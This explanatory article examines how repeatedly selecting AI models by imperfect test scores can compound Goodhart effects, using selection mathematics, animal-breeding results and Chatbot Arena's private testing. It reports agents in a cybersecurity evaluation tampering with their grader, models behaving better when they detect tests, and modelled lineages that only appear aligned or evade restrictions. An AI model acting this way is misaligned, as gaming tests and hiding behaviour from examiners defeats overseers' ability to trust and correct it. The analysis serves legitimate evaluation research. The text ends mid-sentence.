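# One-shot and cumulative selection across AI model generations

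## What it means to select AI models by a test score

Companies that build large AI models train many versions and release few of them, usually choosing the ones that score best on tests. Nobody can observe in advance how a model will behave across millions of conversations, so the tests measure something easier that tends to go along with good behaviour. Anyone who chooses by an imperfect measure selects partly for its errors, a problem that economists and animal breeders met long before AI companies did. It is an open question whether this problem stays small or grows as developers repeat the choice and build each new model from the last one chosen.

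Suppose a developer has ten finished models that share a design but differ in their training data and in the feedback that shaped their behavior. The developer wants to release the one that will most reliably behave as its makers and users intend, a quality called alignment. It gives each model a few hundred awkward requests, grades the answers and gets scores between 71 and 86 out of 100. It releases the model that scored 86 and discards the other nine.

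Each of the ten is a candidate, meaning a model, a checkpoint (a saved state of a model from some point in training) or a training recipe that the developer could keep or discard in that round. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality the developer wants. That quality, here alignment, is the true value. If the developer stops here, it has made a one-shot selection, a single choice among candidates from a fixed source.

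A year later the developer makes ten new candidates from last year's winner, changing something different in each. It runs the alignment test again and keeps the top scorer. This is cumulative selection, in which each round's candidates descend from the previous round's survivors. A model generation is the set of candidates that one released model comes from, plus whatever that set inherits from earlier sets.

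### Four ways a score can mislead

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this happens into four effects. In each, optimisation destroys the statistical relation between the optimiser's goal and the proxy it uses.

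The regressional effect comes from luck. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus random noise, so a candidate with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a lot of noise in its favor. The developer's winner reached 86 partly because the few hundred requests happened to suit it. It might score 82 on a fresh set, but it would still be the most promising of the ten. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect occurs with every inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, says it appears to be the easiest of the four effects to overcome, by applying Bayes's rule. These positions are compatible because a developer who knows how noisy the test is can predict the size of the shortfall and discount for it, but the noise remains and some of the choices will be wrong.

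The extremal effect occurs when scores are so unusual that the ordinary relation between proxy and true value no longer holds. Suppose the alignment test counts refusals of dangerous requests. Among ordinary models, those that refuse more are more careful. But a model that refuses every request on the test may refuse nearly everything, including a nurse's question about a safe dose, in which case a bad model gets a perfect score. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The selector may have fitted too simple a rule to the cases seen so far, or the relation itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply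 and the cases seen so far give little warning.

The causal effect arises when the developer changes the score directly, for example by adding the test's questions and model answers to the training data. This breaks the link that made the score informative. The question of repeated selection concerns the other three effects.

In the adversarial effect, the models being tested, or their developers, respond to the test in ways that raise the score without raising the true value. A company that knows customers choose by a public leaderboard can tune the version it submits to the tastes of the leaderboard's voters. A model can also raise its own score if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, and behaves better when it recognises a test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises hard against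 a learned score. Its experiments could not be expected to show the adversarial effect, because the models were too weak to manipulate the score. The paper cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put roughly 1,200 agents through a cybersecurity evaluation. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts an independent investigation, which found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. The investigation also documented refusals and restraint, and the paper adds that the observations do not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. The episode is good evidence that models can work on the test instead of the task, but not that selection made them do so.

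*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online response to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that luck in measurement hardly seems to be what Goodhart's law was about. Both objections have some force, but the scheme is still useful for choosing among models because each problem needs a different remedy. Adding test questions reduces the effect of luck, but it does not repair a relation that breaks down at high scores, and a model that recognises a short test will probably recognise a long one.

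### Keeping and varying the best attempt

Manheim and Garrabrant mostly analyse a selector who sets a threshold and admits whatever scores above it. They mention evolutionary selection, in which the survivors of one generation give rise to the next, only in a footnote, and set it aside as unnecessary for presenting the basic dynamics. Evolutionary selection is the case that matters for a developer who builds on the model selected the year before.

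The best-known account of why cumulative selection deserves separate treatment comes from biology. Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) contrasts single-step selection, which sorts a set of things once, with cumulative selection, which feeds the result of one sorting into the next. Waves sorting pebbles on a beach by size are an example of single-step selection, because pebbles have no offspring.

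To show how much one-shot and cumulative selection differ, Dawkins imagined a monkey at a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar. The chance that it types the 28 characters of METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL in one try is (1/27)^28, or about 1 in 10^40. He then wrote a program that started with a random string, copied it repeatedly with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the phrase, and repeated the process with that copy. The copy kept in the first round looked as much like gibberish as its parent. By round 30 the phrase was legible, and the program reached it in round 43. Two more runs took 64 and 41 rounds.

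Cumulative selection requires more than copying. Dawkins points out that clouds break up into smaller clouds, yet no lineage of weasel-shaped clouds ever develops. Offspring must resemble their parent more than they resemble any other member of the population, and the chance of leaving offspring must depend on the trait in question.

The comparison with AI models fails at one important point, because Dawkins's program measures closeness to the real target and a developer has only a proxy. (Dawkins's own concern about the example was that natural selection has no distant target at all.) Suppose that the copy of the phrase stored in the program contains four misprints. The best of ten random strings will typically match the stored copy in two or three places, and the average number of those matches that fall on misprints is below 0.5. Cumulative selection ends with all 28 characters matching,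 including the four misprints. The gap between score and true value has grown about tenfold, but the true value has also grown, from two or three correct letters to 24. Repetition by itself can therefore enlarge the error and still leave the selector much better off. For repetition to do harm, the proxy has to fail in some worse way than a fixed number of misprints.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates selection by a test score that is only a proxy for true value. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has an alignment signal, which affects the test score, and a true value, which does not. Models with higher test scores are more likely to leave copies in the next generation. In the simplest version, Eicher varied the correlation between alignment signal and true value from 0 to 1 and ran 50 simulations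 at each setting. The average final test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43, while the average true value ranged from about −0.03 with no correlation to 0.40 with perfect correlation. A developer who saw only the test scores in these simulations could not have known whether the models' true value was high or low.

These numbers illustrate a logical point and don't measure real tests, because Eicher chose the correlations and drew the beliefs from a bell curve. The simplest version also has no mutation, so every child is an exact copy of a parent. Repeated copying can only spread models that were there at the start, which makes it a slow form of one-shot selection. Consistent with this, stronger selection brought the simulation to its end state sooner but changed the final true value little. Dawkins's program improved on its first string because each round introduced new errors to select from.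 AI developers likewise introduce new variation whenever they change the data or the training recipe.

Cumulative selection builds up whatever traits the environment rewards. Brennan and colleagues model agents that can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct, and that leave copies only when they take the action being rewarded at that moment. In a sandbox that rewards only the task, the lineage that always pursues the task grows fastest. If that lineage is then moved to a setting that sometimes rewards conduct, all of it disappears the first time that happens. Real selection among models is seldom so absolute, and a company can repair a model that disappoints, but the example shows how long success under one test can leave a lineage unprepared for what the test omitted.

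### Selection and training

Developers can get a higher test score through selection or training. Selection means keeping or discarding finished models without changing them. Training against a test changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its score. Training against the alignment test therefore pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, and hiding a fault may raise it as much as fixing the fault would.

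Many people who work on AI safety therefore treat a test that only decides which models to discard as much safer than a test that enters training. MacDermott (2025) argues for that view in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, but concedes that real developers use the scores of earlier attempts to choose what to try next. Using scores this way makes cumulative selection possible. Dawkins's program never calculates which letter to change or in which direction, but it still reaches the stored phrase by keeping some copies and discarding others. If developers keep and discard models for enough generations, with each generation built on the last, the difference between discarding models by a test and training on it may become less clear.

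### The claim in three parts

Three propositions make up the claim that repeated selection by an imperfect test ends up acting like training against the test. Evidence for any one of them does not settle the other two.

Selection adds up over repeated rounds only if the gain from this year's choice survives into next year's candidates. Heritability is the share of a selected candidate's advantage that its successors keep on average. If a new design and fresh data wiped out the winner's advantage every year, a decade of testing would amount to ten separate one-shot selections, each slightly affected by luck. If successors keep most of the advantage, a line of models can, over a decade, reach scores that no single choice among ten could have reached. The luck in a score does not carry over in the same way. When a few hundred requests happen to suit a model, its successors gain nothing from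 that on a new set of requests, but they may fully inherit a habit of saying what graders like to read.

It also has to be true that the proxy fails under the amount of selection the rounds add up to. This needs separate evidence, because in the example of the misprinted phrase the rounds add up and the selector still gains. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the objective a developer writes down is in practice always a proxy for what the developer intends, and that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation turns against that intention. This is a reason to be wary of long runs of selection, but it does not show that any actual line of models has come near such a point. The argument also concerns strong optimisation, and choosing one model out of ten each year may or may not add up to that.

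The remaining proposition is that the candidates come to respond to the test, which they can do without scheming or reasoning about their examiners. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models lineages of AI systems that multiply through deployment, vary through training and compete for resources, while humans restrict the systems they judge to be self-serving. When that judgement is imperfect, lineages that merely appear aligned, or that evade the restrictions, can outgrow those that comply. Genuine compliance wins only if the penalties are strong enough to discourage self-serving behaviour but not so strong that appearing aligned or evading restrictions becomes the better strategy. The result is mathematical and has not been tested on real model lineages. The mechanism would still apply if a developer never trained against the alignment test and never meant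 to reward pretence, because recipes that happened to produce good behaviour under examination would stay in use, whatever they produced elsewhere.

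## How far selection moves a score in one round and over many

A developer can estimate how far above average the best of several models will score before testing any of them. The ten models scored between 71 and 86. If scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), that range suggests a standard deviation, the usual distance of a score from the average, of about 5 points. The average would be near 78.5, so the winner's 86 is about one and a half standard deviations above it. The size of that lead in standard deviations depends mainly on how many models the developer compared.

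### The best of n candidates

Put the scores on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and suppose that n candidates are independent draws from the bell curve. The top score is below some value x only if all n scores are below x. If Φ(x) is the chance that one candidate scores below x, the chance that all of them do is Φ(x)^n. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the top score, and the expected top score is the average of x under that density:

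E[top score] = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the bell curve. *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (Michelen, 2019) notes that this average appears to have no closed form for general n. For two candidates it is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.56, and exact expressions exist up to n = 5. Beyond that, a computer has to evaluate the integral. The average is 1.54 standard deviations for ten candidates, 2.0 for 27 and 2.51 for 100. In the example, testing 100 models instead of ten would raise the expected winning score from 86 to about 91.

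The growth is slow because high scores in a bell curve become rare very quickly. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) contains a short proof that the expected top score of n candidates can't exceed √(2 ln n). For any positive t, e^(t × top score) is at most the sum of e^(t × score) over all candidates, and each term in that sum has an average of e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected top score is at most (ln n)/t + t/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 ln n). The bound is loose for small n, giving 2.15 for ten candidates and 3.03 for 100. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) adds a correction term that lowers the figure for 100 to 2.56, close to the true value.

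The proof does not require the candidates to be independent, which is useful because models from one developer share much of their data and code. If the candidates' scores have equal variance but tend to rise and fall together, the best of n gains less than it would if they were independent. The figures above are therefore somewhat too high for a batch of near-copies, unless the developer measures the standard deviation within the batch.

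Selection raises true value by less than it raises the score. Suppose the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A candidate whose score is s standard deviations above average then has an expected true value ρs of its own standard deviations above average. With ρ = 0.5, the best-scoring of ten candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in score and 0.77 in true value, while the best of 100 is 2.51 and 1.25 above. This shortfall is called the regressional Goodhart effect, and under these assumptions comparing more candidates increases both the shortfall and the gain in true value. With the same correlation, the chance that the selected candidate has a lower true value than the average candidate is about one in five for the best of ten and one in twelve for the best of 100.

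### Two measures of selection strength

Standard deviations measure how far a selection moves the score. Researchers use two other measures for the amount of choosing involved, and both depend only on n, the number of candidates. The simpler is log₂ n, the number of bits needed to specify one candidate among n. Picking one of ten takes about 3.3 bits, and picking one of 100 takes about 6.6.

The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of winners differs from the distribution of unselected candidates. It is zero when the two are the same. If u is the fraction of the source that a candidate would beat, then u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for unselected candidates and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners, which is ln n − (n−1)/n nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

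The formula is exact if candidates never tie. For a language model that writes n answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. The actual divergence can be smaller, for instance when the model writes the same answer several times.

| Candidates compared | Expected top score (standard deviations) | Bits | Best-of-n divergence (nats) |
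|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 1.40 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.8 | 2.33 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.6 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.0 | 5.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 19.9 | 12.82 |

Each tenfold increase in candidates adds another 3.3 bits, but it moves the top score by less than the previous tenfold increase did.

### Ten rounds of ten against one round of 100

Animal and plant breeders have a formula for what happens when the winners become parents. The breeder's equation is

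R = h² × S

S, the selection advantage, is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. R, the response, is the amount by which the next generation's average exceeds that of the parents' generation. The symbol h² stands for heritability, a single quantity written as a square for historical reasons. A breeder can divide R by S to get what LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* calls the realised heritability.

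Luck in the test lowers heritability. If the winner scored 86 but would score 82 on fresh requests, successors that inherit all its lasting properties will average 82. They keep 3.5 points of its 7.5-point lead, so heritability is about 0.47.

Two hypothetical developers can each test 100 models. One tests all 100 at once and gets a winner 2.51 standard deviations above the average. The other runs ten rounds of ten candidates and makes each new batch from the previous winner. We assume that each new batch again has a standard deviation of 1 around the average it inherits.

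If successors inherit the whole advantage, each round adds 1.54 and the tenth winner scores 15.4. A single candidate from the original source has about a 1 in 10^53 chance of scoring that high, so one-shot selection would need about 10^53 candidates to match it.

With a heritability of 0.3, each round raises the average by 0.46 standard deviations. After ten rounds, the next batch's average is 4.6 standard deviations above the first batch's. One-shot selection would need about 300,000 candidates to reach that level. The winner of the tenth round scores higher, about 5.7, because it has nine rounds of inherited gains plus its full lead over its own batch. Its successors will inherit only part of that lead.

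With no inheritance, every batch starts from the original average and every winner scores about 1.54. The tenth winner therefore scores lower than the one the other developer found with the same 100 tests. But heritability only has to pass about 0.07 for the tenth winner to score higher than the best of 100.

Repeated selection is powerful because modest improvements are common near the last winner and can add up over many rounds, whereas in a single round one candidate must contain the whole improvement. Choosing one of ten candidates ten times takes 33 bits, as many as choosing one of ten billion once, yet the best of ten billion would score only about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

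Ten rounds of best-of-10 selection add up to a divergence of 14 nats, but a bell curve centred 15.4 standard deviations above another of the same width diverges from it by 15.4²/2, or 118 nats. Selection accounts for only a small part of this, and the rest depends on the developer producing new variation around each winner. Adding up the divergence from each round's selection therefore greatly underestimates how far a line of models has moved.

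Repeated selection benefits the developer by raising true value, as long as the correlation between score and true value holds. If ρ is 0.5 in every batch and successors inherit everything, true value rises by an average of 7.7 standard deviations over ten rounds. The chance that it is below its starting point falls from about one in five after the first round to less than one in 100 after the tenth. The score overstates the gain by 7.7 standard deviations. The correlation may weaken this far from the start, in which case true value might not rise as these figures suggest.

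The figure of 15.4 is also higher than most tests could record. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would put the tenth winner above 150 on a 100-point test. On a real test, the candidates' scores would bunch together near the top long before then, leaving little difference to select on. Results from animal breeding are more modest too. According to *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse*, lines selected in opposite directions typically end up ten to twenty standard deviations apart after 20 to 30 generations.

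### Gains from choosing and losses in passing on

The breeder's equation combines two events, the choice of a parent and the making of its successors. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, separates them. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form for any trait z:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z) among the selected

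Here f is a candidate's fitness (the rate at which it leaves successors), f̄ is the average fitness, and z′ is the average trait of a candidate's successors. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when candidates with more of the trait leave more successors. The second part, the transmission term, measures how successors differ from their parents.

In best-of-10 selection, the winner has ten times the average fitness and the other nine candidates have none. The covariance therefore equals the winner's trait minus the batch average, which is the breeder's selection advantage. For the score, this selection term is 1.54. With a heritability of 0.3, successors lose 70 per cent of the winner's lead, so the transmission term is −1.08. The two terms add up to the same gain of 0.46 per round.

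The Price equation covers more cases than the breeder's equation because z can be a trait that nobody measures, such as true value. If true value has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, its selection term is 0.77, so selection alone would raise it by that much each round. If the rebuild between rounds preserves the habits that earn a high score but lowers true value by 0.9, true value falls by 0.13 per round while the score continues to rise.

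Changes that lower the score itself slow the climb. If every rebuild lowers the line's score by one standard deviation, ten rounds with otherwise full inheritance bring it to 5.4 instead of 15.4. With a loss of 1.54 per rebuild, the line stops advancing. The developer would still see a winner well ahead of the other nine each year, and might not notice that the winners had stopped improving unless it compared them with those of earlier years.

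If there is no transmission change and the trait is fitness itself, the Price equation reduces to Fisher's fundamental theorem, under which average fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. Since a variance cannot be negative, average fitness never falls. Harris shows that this is no longer guaranteed when successors differ from their parents. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, and fitness can follow any sequence over the generations, including a decline to zero.

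Copying errors can also make the highest-scoring variant lose. Harris calculates the long-run growth of a population whose fitness has a single bell-shaped peak, with random mutations pushing offspring away from it. When the typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide, a population that varies in one trait grows at 62 per cent of the rate at the summit. With ten independent traits, it grows at less than 1 per cent of that rate, because almost every offspring misses the peak in some direction. A population on a peak half as high and ten times as wide would grow at about 30 per cent of the taller peak's maximum rate, so it would win. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and Harris cites virus experiments that confirm it. A model whose good score depends on a delicate balance of training choices could be a poor parent for the same reason. Harris doubts that the rest of the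 biological model carries over, because DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible, while a redesign can change a program completely.

### When the variation runs out

The ten-by-ten example assumes that every batch varies as much as the first. If later batches were exact copies of the first winner, the line's score would stay at 1.54. A breeding population loses variation more gradually because several parents with different genes contribute to it.

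Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, worked out how much a population can gain before the original variation is gone. In a small population some gene variants disappear by chance, because few parents breed and each passes on a random half of its genes. This is genetic drift. Its speed depends on the effective population size N, the number of parents in an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate. Drift removes a fraction 1/(2N) of the genetic variation in each generation. If the response shrinks in proportion, and the response in the first generation is R₁, the total is

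R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/2N) + (1 − 1/2N)² + …] = 2N × R₁

A population with an effective size of ten could gain at most 20 times what it gains in the first generation, and Robertson shows that it would reach half of that total within about 14 generations.

The result assumes that gene effects add up without interacting, selection on each gene is weak, no new mutations arise, and drift is the main cause of lost variation. *Long-term Response*, a chapter on the theory of long-term selection, presents 2N times the first response as an upper bound, but Robertson's own paper includes cases that exceed it. If useful variants start rare and selection on them is strong, the total response approaches 4N times the first, because the variants contribute more variation as they become common. The total can be higher still for a recessive variant, which shows its effect only in individuals with two copies. If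 such a variant starts at a frequency of 5 per cent and selection is weak, Robertson's formula gives about 14N times the first response.

A developer who keeps one model is an extreme case of a small population. The factor of two comes from the two copies of each gene that animals and most plants carry. A model has one copy of its design, so with a single survivor the series has only its first term, and the original variation yields 1.54 standard deviations. The remaining 13.9 of the 15.4 standard deviations come from variation that the developer adds later. Breeders who wait for mutation get much less. *Selection Limits*, St. Martin's study of how much further soybean yields could rise, cites the geneticist William Hill's calculation that mutation takes about 20 cycles to become a significant source of variation. AI developers do not have to wait, though their changes can disturb what the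 winner passes on.

Breeding experiments agree with Robertson's theory fairly well. St. Martin describes an analysis by Weber and Diggins of 27 experiments that ran for at least 50 cycles. Populations with larger effective sizes gained more relative to their first response, and those with an effective size below 20 stopped responding before the 50 cycles were over. For an effective size between 5.5 and 7.5, the experimental curve gives a total response of about ten times the first, while Robertson's formula predicts 11 to 15 times. *Chapter 18 Notes*, from a CSHL Press textbook on evolution, calls the fit at 50 generations surprisingly good and explains that the results fall slightly below the prediction because selection and drift both use up variation.

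Selection can stop changing a trait within a few dozen generations. In *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster*, researchers bred fruit flies for resistance or sensitivity to alcohol. After 25 generations, the resistant lines withstood alcohol vapour for about 18 minutes, unselected lines for about eight, and the sensitive lines for less than three. Ten more generations of selection produced almost no further change.

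The theory also implies that selecting fewer, more extreme parents raises the immediate gain but lowers the total gain over many generations. Robertson found that a breeder who measures a fixed number of animals each generation reaches the highest eventual limit by keeping half of them as parents. Best-of-10 selection keeps only one candidate in ten, and it can continue to make progress only if new variation keeps arriving.

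Robertson suggested that breeders could reduce the population once selection had made the useful variants common, since chance would then be less likely to remove them. An experiment that Weber (2004) describes did not support this. The researchers split small lines off from large ones after some selection. The small lines fell behind immediately, and the difference kept growing until the experiment ended.

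Small populations also accumulate traits that nobody chose. In a population of size N, if a harmful gene has an effect smaller than about 1/N, whether it spreads depends more on chance than on selection. A developer who keeps one model in each round passes on everything about that model, including properties unrelated to its score. In the ten-by-ten example with full inheritance, an unrelated trait would not move in any particular direction on average, but it would typically end up about three standard deviations from where it began, since ten random steps of one standard deviation each add up to a typical distance of √10.

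### A century of selecting maize

The Illinois maize experiment is one of the longest tests of cumulative selection. C. G. Hopkins began it at the University of Illinois in 1896 with the variety Burr's White. He and his successors bred one line for high oil in the kernel and another for low oil, and did the same for protein. For most of the experiment they kept about one ear in five. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the first 106 generations.

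The original maize had 47 grams of oil per kilogram. The high-oil line gained an average of 2.2 grams per generation over the first nine generations, and by generation 100 it had reached 224. That rise of 177 grams is roughly 43 standard deviations of the original population, working back from Dudley's figures for generation 61. By generation 100, both the oil and the protein lines had passed anything found in unselected maize, so choosing among the original seeds could not have produced such kernels.

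The rise also exceeds the simple form of Robertson's limit, which is twice the effective population size (2N) times the early response. Dudley reports that inbreeding, the share of genetic variation that a line has lost through the mating of relatives, exceeded 0.8 in every line by generation 70, which implies an effective population size below about 22. With an early response of 2.2 grams, the limit is about 96 grams, little more than half of the actual gain. The early response is uncertain, but even the top of its margin of error gives a limit of only about 126 grams. The maize therefore shows that 2N is not a firm ceiling, but it does not refute the theory as a whole, because Robertson's 4N case for rare variants would allow about 190 grams.

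Dudley considers several explanations for the long response. Many useful variants may have been present but uncommon in Burr's White, and he estimates that those for oil had an average frequency of 20 to 25 per cent. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the high-oil and low-oil lines, each accounting for no more than 2 per cent of it. Genes may also have interacted, so that a variant with no effect in the original maize became useful once selection had changed other genes. New mutations may have helped too. After the researchers began adding nitrogen fertiliser to the high-protein line in generation 53, its response rose from 1.4 to 2.6 grams per generation, presumably because the plants could now express differences that poor soil had hidden. Dudley finds good support for the first two explanations,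 but the data do not show how much each contributed.

The low-oil line began just as fast, losing 2.1 grams of oil per generation. It made no further progress after generation 76 because, according to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, it had almost no oil left to lose. The limit came from the scale, which ends at zero, much as a test with a maximum of 100 limits how far the scores of a line of models can rise.

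The realised heritability of oil fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88, but the response in the high-oil line fell by only about a quarter, to 1.6 grams per generation. It would have fallen by more than four-fifths if the best fifth of ears had exceeded the average by the same margin as before. That margin had grown much wider because the ears in that line had come to differ much more from one another. Selection can therefore still produce fast change when heritability is low, if the individuals in each generation vary enough.

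Traits that the breeders were not selecting for also changed. Between generations 65 and 100, starch in the high-oil line fell from 435 to 336 grams per kilogram as oil rose. Over the first 70 generations, protein increased from 109 to about 150 grams per kilogram in both the high-oil and low-oil lines, so the increase can't have been a simple by-product of more oil.

*Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize* (Leng, 1961) also used the experiment to test forecasts of cumulative selection, comparing predictions with results over 61 generations. Extending the trend line gave seriously inaccurate predictions in at least nine of 12 cases, and a standard formula for the response to selection also did poorly. Leng predicted the high-oil line very accurately by analysing the parts of the kernel that determine its oil content.

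## How many models developers and customers compare

The worked examples assumed ten candidates. A real developer chooses several times while making one product, from a different number of candidates each time, and customers then choose among rival products. Some of these numbers are public, but outsiders can only guess at others.

Developers usually try changes to the data or training recipe on small models first, because full-size training runs are expensive. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work of this kind, in which AI agents tried 1,601 recipes in all. The best recipe for a given fault, such as deception, was typically chosen from about 150. That was a research project. Developers may run several hundred recipe experiments for a flagship product, but this is only a plausible guess.

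The developer then trains a large model and post-trains it to turn a predictor of text into an assistant. The developer can vary the post-training and choose among the results. In the same study, an agent tried more than 50 remedies on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's most capable commercial models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 unreleased variants on a public leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

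Developers probably make the final choice of what to release from only a few candidates. Singh and several co-authors, who work at the AI company Cohere, mention two finalists for one size of its Aya Vision model. Other companies may have two to five finalists, but that range is a guess.

Customers choose among the finished products. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its table for June 2026 includes at least nine developers with a model within 13 points of the leader. Epoch AI also reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so all nine were less than a year behind. Few customers are likely to test all nine. A reasonable guess is that a company running its own trials compares three, and many people use whatever a friend or employer recommends.

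### Meta's private variants

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that Singh and colleagues studied, lets anyone type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ and sets the chance that model i beats model j at θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ). On the Arena scale, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten-to-one odds of beating it, and one that leads by 50 points wins about 57 per cent of the votes.

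Developers could also enter unreleased models under code names, see how they scored and publish only the result they liked. The leaderboard's public data left these tests out, so Singh and colleagues collected their own data. Between January and March 2025, they used a script to ask competing models "Who are you?" and recorded 5,864 contests, about 150 a day. Chatbot Arena discards votes in contests where a model's answer reveals its identity, so the question did not affect the rankings. As a further precaution, the script cast only tie votes.

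When a model consistently named the same company, the researchers credited it to that company. They traced 64 private models to ten providers and could not identify another 14, with code names such as kiwi and pegasus. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard, Google had ten and Amazon seven. OpenAI had three, including one on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images, and Nvidia had two. xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun each had one. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. In about 500 contests on the image leaderboard, they found another 16 from Meta, which brought its total to 43. Cohere had six across the two leaderboards, and Singh and colleagues say it had never tested privately before their study.

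These counts are approximate. Seven of Meta's 27 variants were identified from four or fewer answers each. A model's answer can also point to the wrong company, since Nvidia's test models described themselves as Nvidia models built on Meta's Llama. The script could also have missed variants that appeared only briefly. It ran just before a major Meta release, and other companies may test more variants before their own launches. The code names don't show how many of the 27 competed for the same place in Meta's range, and some may have been models of different sizes that Meta meant to release together.

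Private testing gave developers data as well as scores. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9 per cent with one variant to 19.4 per cent with three. To test the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it and compared them with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the leaderboard. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons, and the copy with 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve (66.5 per cent without Arena data and 65.9 per cent with the most). Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the result does not measure a gain in human votes. The objection is fair, but the experiment shows that a developer could use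 the same round of testing both to choose a model and to train the next one.

### How much the choice raises a score

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so they simulated the benefit of testing several. They drew variants from a distribution with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score in each batch. The best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. (The paper's summary box gives about 100 points for ten variants, which does not fit the detailed account.) In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could test several variants while its rival submitted only one.

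In March 2025, Cohere submitted the same 8-billion-parameter Aya Vision model to the real leaderboard twice, under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95 per cent intervals, chance alone would separate two identical entries by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. A developer who published the better of two such scores would gain about six points on average without improving the model. The two final candidates for the larger Aya Vision model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so the two candidates probably did differ, though chance may account for part of the gap.

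Arena rejected much of this. It replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose themselves, and that the two identical entries had overlapping margins of error. Arena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine in 2025.

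Much of the disagreement is about what to count. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6.3 points. If all 50 variants were equally good, luck alone would make the top score about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure. If the variants instead differ in their appeal to voters with a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from Singh and colleagues, the winner leads the average variant by about 47 points. About 43 of those points are a real difference in appeal, and the other four are luck that will disappear with new votes.

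Singh and colleagues treat the whole lead as bias because a company that can enter only one variant has no chance to gain it. Arena treats the lasting part as a benefit. Its operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, The Decoder reported. That is true to the extent that people vote for what is good for them. If voters also reward flattery or a confident tone, some of the 43 points may come from those, and more votes will not remove those points.

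Arena later changed some of its rules. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer could test privately at once, for instance to three. Arena's April 2026 policy includes neither measure (Arena, 2026). Developers may still test several variants of an unreleased model, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during the test. When they release a model tested this way, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. In its first reply, Arena had promised this label only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while only 47 were on the official list of retired models.

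### Why near-copies count for less

Meta's 27 variants probably had much in common, since one company trained them at about the same time. For a simple model of this, write the score of variant i as

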